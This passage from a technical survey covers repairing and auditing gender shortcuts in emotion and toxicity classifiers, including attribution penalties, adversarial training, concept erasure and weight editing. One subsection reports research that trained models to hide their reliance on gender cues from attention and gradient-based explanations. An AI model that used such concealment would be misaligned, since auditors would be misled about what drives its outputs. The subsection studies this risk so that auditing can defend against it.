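λ is hard to choose using accuracy on held-out texts, because they usually contain the same shortcut as the training texts, so the most accurate model would be one with no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equal. A λ ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger one reduced the network to guessing.

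Their formula gives no penalty when a two-label emotion classifier is undecided, however heavily it relies on the pronoun. With two labels, the gradient of Σ log p_k is the gradient of the logit multiplied by 1 − 2p, which is zero when p is 0.5. In the toy classifier, the penalty on "she" is almost four times as large in "She was furious" as in "She was upset". A neural network could keep the penalty low by ignoring the pronoun in clear texts and using it in ambiguous ones, where relying on it does the most harm. Penalising the gradient of the contrast between sadness and anger would avoid this.

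Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, penalised Integrated Gradients scores instead. Their penalty term is λ × Σ (aᵢ − tᵢ)², where aᵢ is a word's score and tᵢ is the target score the developer chooses for it. They set the target to zero for identity words such as "gay" in a classifier of toxic Wikipedia comments, and compared this with replacing all identity words with one placeholder. The table also gives the AUC on template sentences, which is the chance that a random toxic sentence gets a higher toxicity score than a random harmless one.

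| Training | F1 on real comments | AUC on templates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 |
| Placeholder for identity words | 0.607 | 0.930 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.952 |

The penalty changed the model's outputs as well as its attribution maps. Without it, the model gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. With it, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144. The penalty increased training time from one minute to 30, but using 10 points instead of 50 for each attribution reduced that to six minutes. Liu and Avci also applied the penalty to a classifier they had already trained, and two more passes through the data removed most of the bias on the templates.

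They concede that the model then ignores an identity word even when someone uses it as an insult. An emotion classifier could similarly lose the meaning of "husband" in "My husband died."

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried to avoid this loss. To score a word, they used a language model to create many versions of the text with different nearby words, masked the word in each version, and averaged the change in the classifier's output. Penalising this average discourages the classifier from reacting to the word alone but still lets it use the word in combination with others. They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and applied the penalty to 25 identity words. They counted false alarms on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained those words but no hate speech apart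 from quotations.

| Method | F1 on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9% | 77.8% |
| Identity words removed | 63.4% | 89.8% |
| Penalty, strength 0.1 | 69.5% | 83.2% |
| Penalty, strength 1 | 66.7% | 90.1% |

The stronger penalty reduced false alarms as much as removing the words did, and its F1 score was three points higher. Each figure averages ten runs, so this advantage is real. The weaker penalty's gain over ordinary BERT on Gab posts is small enough to be chance.

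All three methods need a list of cues. Ross and colleagues suggest a method that doesn't. They train a model, penalise the inputs with the largest gradients, and train again, so that a person can compare models that rely on different evidence. This worked on the digits after one round. In an emotion classifier, words like "crying" would probably have the largest gradients, so the first round would suppress real evidence and not "she".

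### A clean map with the shortcut still in place

The obvious objection is that training could lower the attribution scores without removing the shortcut. A small example shows that this is possible. Suppose a model's sadness output depends on two words:

| Text | Output |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0 |
| "she" alone | −0.5 |
| "cried" alone | 0 |
| "She cried" | +0.5 |

Suppose a classifier gives both the empty text and "cried" a score of 0. Adding "she" lowers the first score by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, so the Shapley value of "she" is the average of the two effects, which is zero. If "he" has no effect, "She cried" scores 0.5 and "He cried" scores 0, and a penalty on Shapley values would not correct this swap gap of 0.5. Integrated Gradients also gives "she" a score of zero if the network computes its output as s × c − s²/2, where s and c stand for the presence of "she" and "cried".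 The method of Kennedy and colleagues averages over many contexts, so positive and negative effects can cancel there too.

Leave-one-out would catch this model, but it can miss a pronoun when another gender cue in the sentence carries the same information.

Researchers have also produced misleading maps on purpose. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. They removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians, so gender was a useful cue. One recurrent network was right 96.4% of the time and gave gender words half its attention. A manipulated version was just as accurate but gave them less than 0.1%. Without the gender words, the same kind of network was right only 93.3% of the time, so the manipulated one must still have used them. Three graduate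 students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's.

Gradient maps can also be manipulated. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, merged a text model with a second network that dominated its gradients without affecting its predictions. The resulting maps could be made to highlight only stopwords. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, altered trained models so that several popular attribution methods no longer revealed the models' use of a sensitive feature, with little change in accuracy.

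The training methods honest developers use to reduce bias are uncomfortably similar to those used to deceive. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) takes its penalty for repairing hate speech classifiers from work by Dimanov and colleagues on concealment. The penalty did reduce bias in the experiments. For gender, most versions narrowed the differences between comments about women and men in accuracy and in the share of toxic comments missed, with little or no loss of overall accuracy. For race, the penalty also reduced the swap gap.

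Wang and colleagues attribute the better outcome to tuning the strength of the penalty for a balance of accuracy and fairness, rather than for accuracy as Dimanov and colleagues had done. That explanation also fits the attention results. Among the models that had stayed accurate, Pruthi and colleagues kept the one with the lowest attention to gender words, which is likely to select a model that still uses those words. Penalising attention worked well on BERT when researchers selected models by their fairness.

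The gender result is a weak test of the objection, though, because even before any repair, swapping gender words changed BERT's probabilities by only 0.66 percentage points on average, compared with 3.17 for race.

The 2025 study also checked whether maps could still reveal bias after the repair. In models repaired for race, leave-one-out scores and the lengths of most gradients still tracked the swap gap across texts. Attention maps became much less informative, especially when the penalty had targeted attention. Integrated Gradients also did worse after gradient-based penalties. None of the methods was reliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Measuring the swap gap on held-out texts worked better and usually took less computation.

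So the objection applies to using the map as proof of repair, but not to using the penalty. A developer should choose λ by the swap gap, include ambiguous texts when measuring it, and compute the final maps with a different method from the one used in the loss.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training works on the classifier's internal representation of a text, the list of numbers from which its last layer predicts the emotion. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict gender from the same numbers. The two parts have opposed losses:

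- The adversary minimises cross-entropy(gender).
- The emotion classifier minimises cross-entropy(emotion) − λ × cross-entropy(gender).

In adversarial training, the classifier lowers its loss by making gender harder for a second network, the adversary, to predict. If it succeeds completely, the last layer has no gender information to use, whether from "she" or from "make-up". The developer needs a gender label for every training text but no list of words. If the adversary is weak, a stronger network might still recover the gender, so it makes sense to train a new one afterwards to check.

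Odbal and colleagues compared adversarial training with several other methods on datasets labelled for both emotion and gender. They report that it reduced "tpr" by about 0.02 to 0.03. This presumably refers to the difference between the genders in true-positive rate, the share of texts with a given emotion that the model correctly identifies. If a classifier recognised 80% of sadness for one gender and 74% for the other, a reduction of that size would narrow the gap from six points to three or four. Performance fell by less than one point, less than with the other methods they tried.

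This is the best evidence that such a repair can work on emotion classifiers without ruining them, but it shows only a modest improvement in error rates. The gap in true-positive rate can shrink even if swapping "she" and "he" still changes the output, so a developer concerned about pronouns would still have to run a swap test.

The drawbacks can be far greater. The anonymous paper *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* applied adversarial training to BERT for classifying book reviews as positive or negative, with the writer's gender inferred from the name, and for detecting toxic comments about men or women.

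| | Book reviews: accuracy | Book reviews: gender gap | Toxic comments: accuracy | Toxic comments: gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 93.6% | 19.4 points | 84.3% | 19.2 points |
| Adversarial training | 76.2% | 7.4 points | 79.2% | 3.0 points |

The gap is the difference in how often the model predicts a given label for men and for women. In the dataset, the share of positive reviews was about 20 points higher for women, so narrowing the gap below that required some errors. With equal numbers of reviews by men and women, even the best possible classifier would get about 6% wrong at a gap of 7.4 points. The actual error rate was 24%, so most of the errors came from the training rather than the goal. A different goal, such as equal true-positive rates, would also have allowed the model to reproduce the real difference.

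The same paper adds a penalty aimed at proxy cues. A helper model learns to predict gender, and the main model pays a price for attending to the same words:

penalty = λ × cos(main model's attention, helper's attention)².

This reduced the overlap between the words that the two models attended to most, but lowered accuracy by another three to four points. The overlap is a poor measure of success, because low attention to a word doesn't prove that a model ignores it. The penalty would also discourage an emotion classifier from attending to "delightful", which predicts gender but is also evidence of joy.

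### Down-weighting easy examples

Odbal and colleagues also tried products of experts, example weights and variants of focal loss. These methods reduce the influence of texts that a model can classify correctly using only a shortcut.

A product of experts starts with a deliberately biased model, for example one that receives only the gender words. The developer then trains the main model while adding the biased model's logit to its own:

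combined logit = main logit + biased logit.

In the toy data, the biased model learns a logit of +0.69 for "she", which matches the share of sad texts. Using the pronoun in the main model as well would not lower the training loss further, so the main model's weight for "she" can stay at zero. After training, the developer discards the biased model and keeps the main one.

Weighting the training texts is another way to achieve the same result. Each text gets the weight 1 − b, where b is the probability that the biased model assigns to the correct label. The 200 sad texts with "she" each get a weight of one third and the 100 angry ones each get two thirds, so both groups count as about 67 texts.

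Focal loss multiplies a text's loss by (1 − p)^γ. In the standard version, p is the main model's probability for the correct label. A variant replaces p with the biased model's probability, b. A larger γ can make this variant overcorrect. With γ = 2, the sad texts count as 22 and the angry ones as 44, so "she" becomes a sign of anger.

If the cues are unknown, the biased model can be a small network or one trained very briefly, because shortcuts are thought to be easy to learn. But in emotion data, legitimate cues such as "furious" are also easy to learn. Down-weighting every text with an obvious emotion word would make the classifier learn mostly from ambiguous and mislabelled texts.

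### Training for the worst group

Group methods divide the training texts by label and cue. The toy data form six groups:

| | "she" | "he" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Anger | 100 | 200 | 200 |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all texts. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in g).

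Suppose again that the pronoun is the only evidence. A model that uses it has a loss of 0.41 on the sad texts with "she" and 1.10 on the angry ones, for an average of 0.64. A model that ignores it has a loss of 0.69 on both. Ordinary training yields the first model because its average loss is lower (0.64 versus 0.69), while Group DRO yields the second because its highest group loss is lower (0.69 versus 1.10).

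The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step, it multiplies each weight by e^(η × group loss), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the model on the weighted loss. η controls how fast the weights change.

Group DRO has two problems with emotion data. First, GoEmotions has 27 emotions plus neutral, so three cue values give 84 groups, and some will be tiny. Second, the worst group may have an emotion that is hard to classify, such as grief, or many wrong labels. Training would then concentrate on that group even if gender had nothing to do with its errors. Comparing each group's loss with the average loss for its emotion would keep training focused on gender differences.

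Retraining only the last layer takes less computation than retraining the whole network. The developer freezes the other layers, draws equal numbers of texts from each group, and fits a new last layer to them. This works if the frozen representation contains good evidence of emotion that the old last layer underused. It can't separate "she" from "upset" if earlier layers have already blended them. The smallest group also limits the sample size. If it has 12 texts, six equal groups provide only 72, far too few to fit the 768 weights per label of a standard BERT classifier without strong regularisation. Ravuru and Srivastava repaired their toxicity model this way, using groups formed from confirmed cues.

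Improving the groups' accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce the swap gap. Wang and colleagues compared BERT models trained on ordinary and balanced data, with these results for comments about women and men:

| Training data | Accuracy | Difference in share of toxic comments missed | Average swap gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.1% | 12.0 points | 0.66 points |
| Balanced by gender | 87.3% | 5.4 points | 0.42 points |
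| Balanced by gender and label | 87.0% | 7.3 points | 0.98 points |

Both kinds of balancing narrowed the difference in missed comments, but the second increased the swap gap. For race, both increased the swap gap, from 3.17 points to 3.79 with the first and 4.43 with the second.

### Projecting gender out of the representation

The remaining methods start from a model that someone has already trained. Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) fits a linear classifier that predicts gender from the representation h. The classifier's weights w point in the direction that best separates the genders, and INLP removes that direction:

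new h = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] × w.

It then fits another gender classifier to what remains and removes the direction that classifier uses, repeating this until a linear classifier can predict gender no better than chance. Each round may also remove useful information.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs a single step. For two genders, let δ be the average representation of texts about women minus the average for men, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix of the representations. Then

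new h = h − δ × [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ].

The formula makes the smallest change to the representations that gives both genders the same average, which is enough to prevent any linear classifier from recovering gender. Any linear last layer then gives texts about women and men the same average score for each emotion. Individual pairs can still have a swap gap, since only the averages have to match. Any later nonlinear layers may still recover the gender.

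δ depends heavily on the texts used to calculate it. In the toy data, texts with "she" are labelled sad more often, so δ contains some sadness as well as gender, and erasing it would weaken the classifier's evidence of sadness. Using swapped pairs avoids this because both versions describe the same event.

Erasing a cue can greatly reduce accuracy when the cue overlaps with the task. Ravuru and Srivastava erased eight sentiment words, and accuracy on long film reviews fell sharply. This is an extreme case because those words were legitimate evidence. Gender should overlap less with emotion, but nobody seems to have published how much accuracy an emotion classifier loses when gender is erased.

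### Editing the weights with GRADIEND

*GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) changes the pretrained model's weights instead of its representations. It gives sentences with a missing pronoun, like "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", to a model such as BERT. For each sentence, it computes two gradients over the model's weights, one for a training step towards "she" and one towards "he". The difference between them indicates which weights link the name to the pronoun.

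A small encoder compresses the gradient for the correct pronoun, g, into a single number between −1 and 1, and a decoder expands this number into an estimate of the difference:

h = tanh(w · g + b), estimated difference = h × v + c.

After training, h should represent gender. The developer picks a value of h and a step size α, then adds α × (h × v + c) to the model's weights. This change strengthens or weakens the gender association, depending on the sign.

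In tests on four models, including BERT and RoBERTa, the number was close to −1 or +1 for sentences with a missing gendered pronoun and separated the two genders almost perfectly. It was usually closer to zero when the missing word was neutral, though less reliably. Drechsel and Herbold then tried 240 combinations of h and α for each model, looking for one that made male and female names about equally likely in stereotyped sentences without harming general language ability. They report state-of-the-art results from combining the method with INLP.

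None of this involved emotion labels. The method addresses associations from pretraining, and fine-tuning the edited model on biased emotion data could reintroduce the shortcut. The encoder and decoder together also have about three times as many parameters as the part of the model they edit.

### Switching off attention heads

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a cue in film reviews, then located and disabled the parts of the model that processed it. Their task was sentiment classification, but their cues were people's names, which makes the study one of the closer parallels to a gender cue.

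They trained GPT-2 on 24,862 two-sentence excerpts, half positive and half negative. In a few of the positive ones they inserted a "good" actor, such as Morgan Freeman, and in a few negative ones a "bad" actor, such as Adam Sandler. (They chose the actors arbitrarily and replaced men with men and women with women.) Each of about 10,000 test reviews then appeared with its original name, the good actor and the bad actor. With planted names in 0.3% of the training reviews, or 72 of them, the average accuracy over four trained models was:

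| Review | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

The misleading name lowered accuracy by 29.8 points in positive reviews and 36.5 in negative ones, an average of 33 points. The average drop was 11 points when the names appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and 72 points when they appeared in 1%.

The drop was also larger when a name went with its label more consistently. It was 19 points when 90% of the reviews with the name had the matching label, and 3 points when 70% did. In the toy data, "she" goes with its label two thirds of the time, which is close to the 70% case. But "she" appears in 30% of those texts, so the model has far more opportunity to learn a weak association.

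To find the responsible parts, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with a random name of the same length and gender. They copied the activity of one component from the second run into the first and measured how much the output changed. A few attention heads, all in the last layers, had by far the largest direct effect. Attention heads carry information from one word's position to another. The researchers call these ones Label Heads because their output already favours one label. Earlier layers, especially the first, seem to add information associated with the name, which the Label Heads then carry to the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

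GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the representation of a name isn't affected by the words after it. If that representation already favours "negative", the model has in effect chosen a label before processing the rest of the review. Copying just this pathway from the bad-actor run into the random-name run reproduced 57% of the name's effect in positive reviews and 69% in negative ones, so the rest of the effect must come through other pathways.

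The finding led to a new attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution. It first selects the heads whose output clearly favours one label. A word's score is then

score(i) = Σ over selected heads of [attention to word i] × [how far word i's information, after passing through the head, favours one label].

Plain attention shows where a head gets its information, and the second factor adds which label that information supports. The method needs one run of the model and no gradients. It separated planted names from random ones about as well as LIME and better than Integrated Gradients. It also left the widest margin between the two groups, which helps an auditor who has to set a threshold without knowing the cue.

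It also tends to assign credit to the token that completes a phrase. In the rating "4/10", most of the credit goes to "10", because the rating is incomplete until then. When the model has properly combined a whole sentence, the credit could go to the full stop. An auditor who saw a low score for "she" might therefore have to look at the words after it.

Disabling the Label Heads largely removed the effect of the planted names in the model they examined:

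| Review | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, before | 97.7% | 82.5% | 62.9% |
| Positive, after | 89.4% | 82.2% | 81.4% |
| Negative, before | 31.6% | 72.5% | 88.7% |
| Negative, after | 61.8% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The average drop from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy with the original names hardly changed. The drop is now less than one point when the bad actor's name is in a positive review, but still 11 points when the good actor's name is in a negative one.

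A gender shortcut would probably be harder to switch off. Eshuijs and colleagues found that rarer names involved more components, which suggests that a weakly learned cue may not depend on a small set of heads that could be disabled. They also note that later heads can compensate for disabled ones. Pronouns matter for grammar and for keeping track of people, so the heads that carry the shortcut may also be needed for those tasks. Many emotion classifiers use BERT or RoBERTa, which read in both directions, so a signal at the position of "she" could already include information from the rest of the sentence.

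To try this on an emotion classifier, a developer could use swapped pairs for the two runs and the contrast between sadness and anger as the output. They would then disable the heads that change this contrast when the pronoun changes but not when "furious" replaces "upset".

### Choosing a method

All of these methods need access to the model's internals. If a commercial model only returns outputs, the practical alternative is to mask gender words in the input.

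| Method | Access | Cues | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution penalty | Training or fine-tuning | Known word list | Ordinary training set; more computation |
| Adversarial training | Training or fine-tuning | Unknown cues are fine, but each text needs a gender label | Large enough to train the adversary |
| Down-weighting | Training or fine-tuning | Known, or guessed by a biased model | Large, with reliable labels on the harder texts |
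| Group DRO | Training or fine-tuning | Known | Many texts in every group |
| Last-layer retraining | Representations and last layer | Known | Moderate, but balanced across groups |
| INLP or LEACE | Representations | Unknown cues are fine, but texts need gender labels | Moderate; preferably swapped pairs |
| GRADIEND | All weights, before fine-tuning | Names and pronouns | Thousands of template sentences; no emotion labels |
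| Disabling heads | Individual attention heads | Known, for the paired runs | A few hundred pairs, plus a test set |

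## Judging the repaired classifier

A repair can remove a gender shortcut, but it can also hide the shortcut, move it to another word or damage the model's ability to recognise emotion. No single test separates these outcomes, so the auditor runs five checks in this order:

| Check | A pass means | A failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Swap gap on gender cues not used in the repair | The repair extends to gender words it didn't target | The model ignores only the words in the repair |
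| Worst-group accuracy | No combination of emotion and gender cue does badly | The shortcut remains for one group, or that group's emotion is hard to recognise |
| Attribution scores from a second method | Gender cues score no higher than neutral words | The shortcut may be hidden, or may have moved to a proxy cue |
| Accuracy on ambiguous texts | The model still uses weak evidence of emotion | The repair removed evidence along with the cue |
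| Error rates by writer's gender | The model works about equally well on men's and women's writing | The model misses one gender's emotions more often, whether or not gender words are the reason |

The swap test comes first because it needs no labels, so the auditor can return a model that fails it to the developer before anyone pays for labeling. The auditor should set the limit for each check in advance and use texts that were not used in the repair. For example, if the developer tuned a penalty's strength on certain swapped pairs, testing on those pairs will make the repair look better than it is.

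### Swap gap on new cues

A classifier repaired with "she" and "he" may still react to "my aunt" and "my uncle". To check for this, the auditor has to keep some gender cues out of the repair. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) did this with toxic-comment classifiers by randomly dividing 47 identity words, such as "gay", into 35 for training and 12 for testing. They also tested three two-word terms, which their masking method couldn't handle in training.

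The developer might repair the model using pronouns, "wife" and "husband", and half of the first names. The auditor would then test it on "aunt" and "uncle", "girlfriend" and "boyfriend", and the remaining names. Suppose the mean absolute gap falls from 0.12 to 0.02 on the repaired cues but only from 0.11 to 0.09 on the new ones. If swapping one woman's name for another also moves the output by 0.02, the model passes on the repaired cues but fails on gender words in general. If the repair masks words in every input, only the results on new cues are informative.

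The auditor should pass the classifier only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the limit. A statistically non-significant gap isn't enough, because a small test can miss a large gap. With a mean gap of 0.005, a standard deviation of 0.05 and 400 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.01, which is within a limit of 0.02. With 25 pairs, it runs from about −0.015 to 0.025, which extends past the limit, so the auditor needs more pairs.

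### Worst-group accuracy

These invented results show a successful repair, with anger and "she" as the worst group:

| Group | Test texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, "she" | 200 | 90% | 82% |
| Anger, "she" | 100 | 62% | 76% |
| Sadness, "he" | 100 | 64% | 77% |
| Anger, "he" | 200 | 91% | 83% |
| All texts | 600 | 81.3% | 80.5% |

The average score falls slightly because the model no longer gets examples right by following the pronoun, but the worst group's score rises by 14 points. An auditor who looked only at the average would therefore reject this repair.

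The lowest of many accuracies is noisy. If each of the 84 possible groups in GoEmotions had 25 texts and a true accuracy of 80%, the worst one would typically score about 60% by chance. The auditor should either pool rare emotions or report confidence intervals, and should also compare groups that share an emotion. If the model gets 60% of the anger texts right with either pronoun, it has trouble with anger rather than with gender.

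Wrong labels can also lower the score. If raters marked some angry women as sad, a repaired model that correctly outputs anger for those texts will be marked wrong. Someone should reread a sample of the model's errors on the worst-scoring group before the developer tries to fix them.

### Attributions from a second method

Training that penalises the attribution scores of gender words can lower those scores without removing the shortcut, so the auditor needs to check the classifier with a method that the repair didn't use. If the penalty was on Integrated Gradients scores, for example, the auditor could remove all the gender cues from a sentence at once and measure how much the classifier's output changes.

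Comparing the scores before and after the repair is more useful than looking at the new scores alone. The auditor computes each word's average absolute score for both models and sorts the vocabulary by the difference:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| she | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| make-up | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| crying | 1.95 | 1.90 |
| it, that, with | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In this invented case, the score for "she" has fallen to the level of neutral words and "crying" has kept its influence, but "make-up" now has much of the influence that "she" had. The auditor would then edit "make-up" out of real texts to confirm that the model uses it. If the score for "crying" had fallen sharply, that would mean the repair had weakened real evidence. The repair has failed if the swap gap remains, even if the attribution scores for gender words are low.

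### Accuracy on ambiguous texts

A shortcut has the most influence on texts with no clear emotion word, and a repair can also do the most damage on these texts. To collect them, the auditor can choose texts on which raters disagreed, or texts that a separate model classifies with low confidence once the gender words are masked. Choosing texts that the repaired model itself classifies with low confidence would bias the comparison against it.

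The test set should contain each gender cue equally often under each emotion. In the toy data, a model that follows the pronoun gets 67% of the ambiguous texts right on a test set where "she" goes with sadness two thirds of the time, but only 50% on a balanced one. A repaired model that makes some use of other words might get 60% on both. It would then score lower than the original on the unbalanced set but higher on the balanced set, which is the result that matters. If accuracy on the balanced set drops after the repair, this suggests that the repair has removed useful evidence, such as what "husband" adds to "My husband died".

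The auditor should also check the probabilities themselves. Without the pronoun, the toy classifier gives "upset" a sadness probability of 0.55. A repaired model that gave both "She was upset" and "He was upset" a probability of 0.95 would have no swap gap but would be far too confident.

The correct label for an ambiguous text depends on whom the auditor asks. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outside annotators' labels with the writers' own. For broad categories of emotion, annotators demographically similar to the writer recovered more of the writer's labels, with a median recall of 1.00 against 0.50 for dissimilar annotators. Both groups of annotators had a median F1 score of 0.67, so the similar annotators weren't clearly more accurate overall. Still, raters who resemble one group of writers may miss more of what other writers felt. If the aim is to recover the writer's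 emotion, the writer's own labels are safer.

### Error rates by the writer's gender

The largest study of this kind for text, by Smirnov and colleagues, used posts from TalkLife, where writers choose one of 64 mood tags for a post and can state their gender in their profile. The researchers selected 16 tags and kept posts of 5 to 512 tokens by people who gave their gender as male or female. This left 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 people, written between 2011 and 2019.

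Earlier research suggested that models might do worse on women's posts, because women appear less often in training data, or on men's, because men tend to express emotion less openly. Smirnov and colleagues published their analysis plan, including significance thresholds, in advance. They tested transformer-based classifiers, such as SiEBERT and Emotion English DistilRoBERTa, and three dictionary methods, which look up words in lists of emotional terms. They later added nine language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. The study covers 414 combinations, from 18 sets of outputs and 23 classes (16 mood tags, five emotions and two sentiments).

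Because the models use different labels, the researchers converted every output to positive, negative or neutral. They measured two kinds of error. A valence error is a positive output for a negative post, or the reverse. A salience error is a neutral output for a post that its writer had tagged with an emotion. Each rate excludes posts with the other kind of error. If a model labels a third of the negative posts positive, a third neutral and a third negative, both rates are 50%, although 67% of the labels are wrong.

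For the classifiers and dictionaries, the numbers of combinations in which men had a significantly higher valence error were:

| Level | Combinations | Significantly higher for men |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 18 | 18 |
| Emotion | 45 | 43 |
| Mood tag | 144 | 115 |

The error rate for women was not significantly higher in any of them. All nine language models also made more errors of both kinds on men's posts, though Smirnov and colleagues treat this part as exploratory because it wasn't in the original plan. To protect users' privacy, they ran only models they could download, which left out the leading commercial ones.

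The consistency is more convincing than the individual p-values. The test treats posts as independent, but the average person wrote about 12 of them, and with 1.7 million posts even a small difference is statistically significant. Smirnov and colleagues also didn't check whether a model can tell one negative emotion from another, so labeling an angry post as fear doesn't count as an error. They expect that a finer task would show more errors and perhaps a larger gender difference.

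### Why a model with no swap gap can fail

None of the models received the writer's gender, and a swap test can't detect a difference that arises from how people write. Suppose a classifier ignores gender words completely but misses the emotion in 20% of explicit posts and 60% of understated ones. If 25% of women's posts and 42.5% of men's are understated, the error rates are

women: 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%

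men: 0.575 × 20% + 0.425 × 60% = 37%.

The swap gap is zero, and the model still misses more of what men feel.

The TalkLife results therefore don't show that gender words cause the errors. Writing style could be a cause, and men may also use the mood tags differently, for example by choosing "excited" for a post whose text is flat. Gender words could still contribute, since women may mention a boyfriend or husband more often and a model may treat those words as signs of emotion. Masking the gender words in all the posts and measuring the errors again would show how much of the difference depends on those words.

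Smirnov and colleagues suspected that the models had learned from annotators who are worse at recognising men's emotions. They checked this on enISEAR, a set of 1,001 English descriptions of emotional events by writers of known gender. Five annotators read each description with the emotion word removed and chose one of seven emotions. They were wrong 27.8% of the time on men's descriptions and 23.6% on women's. The majority vote was wrong 23.4% of the time for men and 18.2% for women.

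The direction matches, but the evidence is modest. The first comparison treats 5,005 labels as independent although each text has five, and the majority-vote result is barely significant (p = 0.047). These annotators also didn't label the data used to train the tested models. Mislabeled training posts wouldn't explain the dictionary methods' errors well, because those methods use word lists rather than labeled posts. The errors fit better with the idea that men's posts contain fewer openly emotional words, or that men's tags match their words less closely.

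An auditor needs about 700 self-labeled posts by each gender for each emotion to tell a 30% error rate from a 37% one, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor should report both error rates as well as the gap. If a repair raises women's error rate from 30% to 33% and leaves men's at 37%, the gap narrows only because the classifier has become less accurate for women.

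### The bias attribution factor

Researchers often compare how common an emotion is in two groups, or in one group before and after an event. Unequal error rates can create a difference between groups that feel the same. Suppose a fraction f of posts by women and by men express sadness. The classifier misses a share e of the women's sad posts and e + Δ of the men's. The shares of posts it detects as sad are then

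women: f × (1 − e)

men: f × (1 − e − Δ).

Smirnov and colleagues define the bias attribution factor as the relative difference between them:

k̂ = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1.

The true frequency f cancels. With error rates of 30% and 37%, the factor is 0.70 / 0.63 − 1 = 0.11, so sadness looks 11% more common among women even though it is equally common in both groups.

The factor exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood tag, and it reached about 50% in the worst. The averages across models differ widely by tag:

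| Mood tag | Average factor |
|---|---|
| Excited | 23.7% |
| Furious | 16.6% |
| Lonely | 15.5% |
| Anxious | 12.4% |
| Sad | 8.6% |
| Angry | 5.3% |
| Annoyed | 3.8% |

For comparison, Smirnov and colleagues cite a 40% increase in sadness in the United States after the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and a 20% increase in anxiety after the election of a prime minister in Spain. A 15% difference is large enough to be mistaken for the effect of an important event.

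But the formula describes an extreme case, in which women wrote all the posts in one group and men wrote all those in the other. If men wrote a share m of a group's posts, the detected share is f × (1 − e − mΔ). With the same error rates, a fall in men's share from 60% to 40% makes sadness appear to rise by only 2%. The full factor is more relevant to comparisons between communities where men write very different shares of the posts, such as a forum for new mothers and one for military veterans.

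The factor also depends on how good the classifier is overall. A seven-point difference gives a factor of 8% if the model misses 10% of women's posts, and 21% if it misses 60%. A high average for "excited" may therefore be partly due to models often missing this tag in everyone's posts.

The formula also omits false alarms. Suppose 20% of posts are sad and the classifier wrongly detects sadness in 5% of the others. It then labels 18% of women's posts and 16.6% of men's as sad, a relative difference of 8% rather than 11%. If the false-alarm rate for men's posts were 6.75%, the two shares would be equal, and the comparison would look fair even though the classifier missed sadness more often and raised more false alarms in men's posts.

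### Equal treatment or equal error rates

Garg and colleagues explain how a classifier can pass the swap test and have unequal error rates, or fail it and have equal ones. Suppose "she" appears only in texts about illness and "he" only in texts about quarrels. A model that classifies all of these correctly has equal error rates, but it may fail on a text about a man's illness, which the data doesn't contain. Another model may give the same output after every swap but classify only the texts about illness correctly, so all its errors would be on texts about men.

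Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, measured both the swap gap and the gap in error rates between male and female subjects in classifiers that predict people's occupations from their biographies. In a simple model with one weight per word, they set the weights of all gender words to zero. This removed the swap gap for every occupation, but for most occupations the model still identified the occupation correctly more often for one gender. With the original weights, the two measures favoured opposite genders for architects, filmmakers and pastors. For example, the model identified female architects more often than male ones, even though female words lowered its score for "architect". Other words in the women's biographies must have more than offset that effect.

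Repairs aimed at one gap didn't reliably close the other. Training on swapped copies reduced BERT's swap gap but did little to reduce the difference in error rates, and combining both kinds of repair gave the best overall result. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* offers a possible explanation. It creates counterfactual biographies by changing the gender information in a model's representation and turning the result back into text, which can alter more than the listed gender words. Adding these texts to the training data narrowed the difference in error rates more than deleting the gender words did, without lowering accuracy. Neither study used emotion labels.

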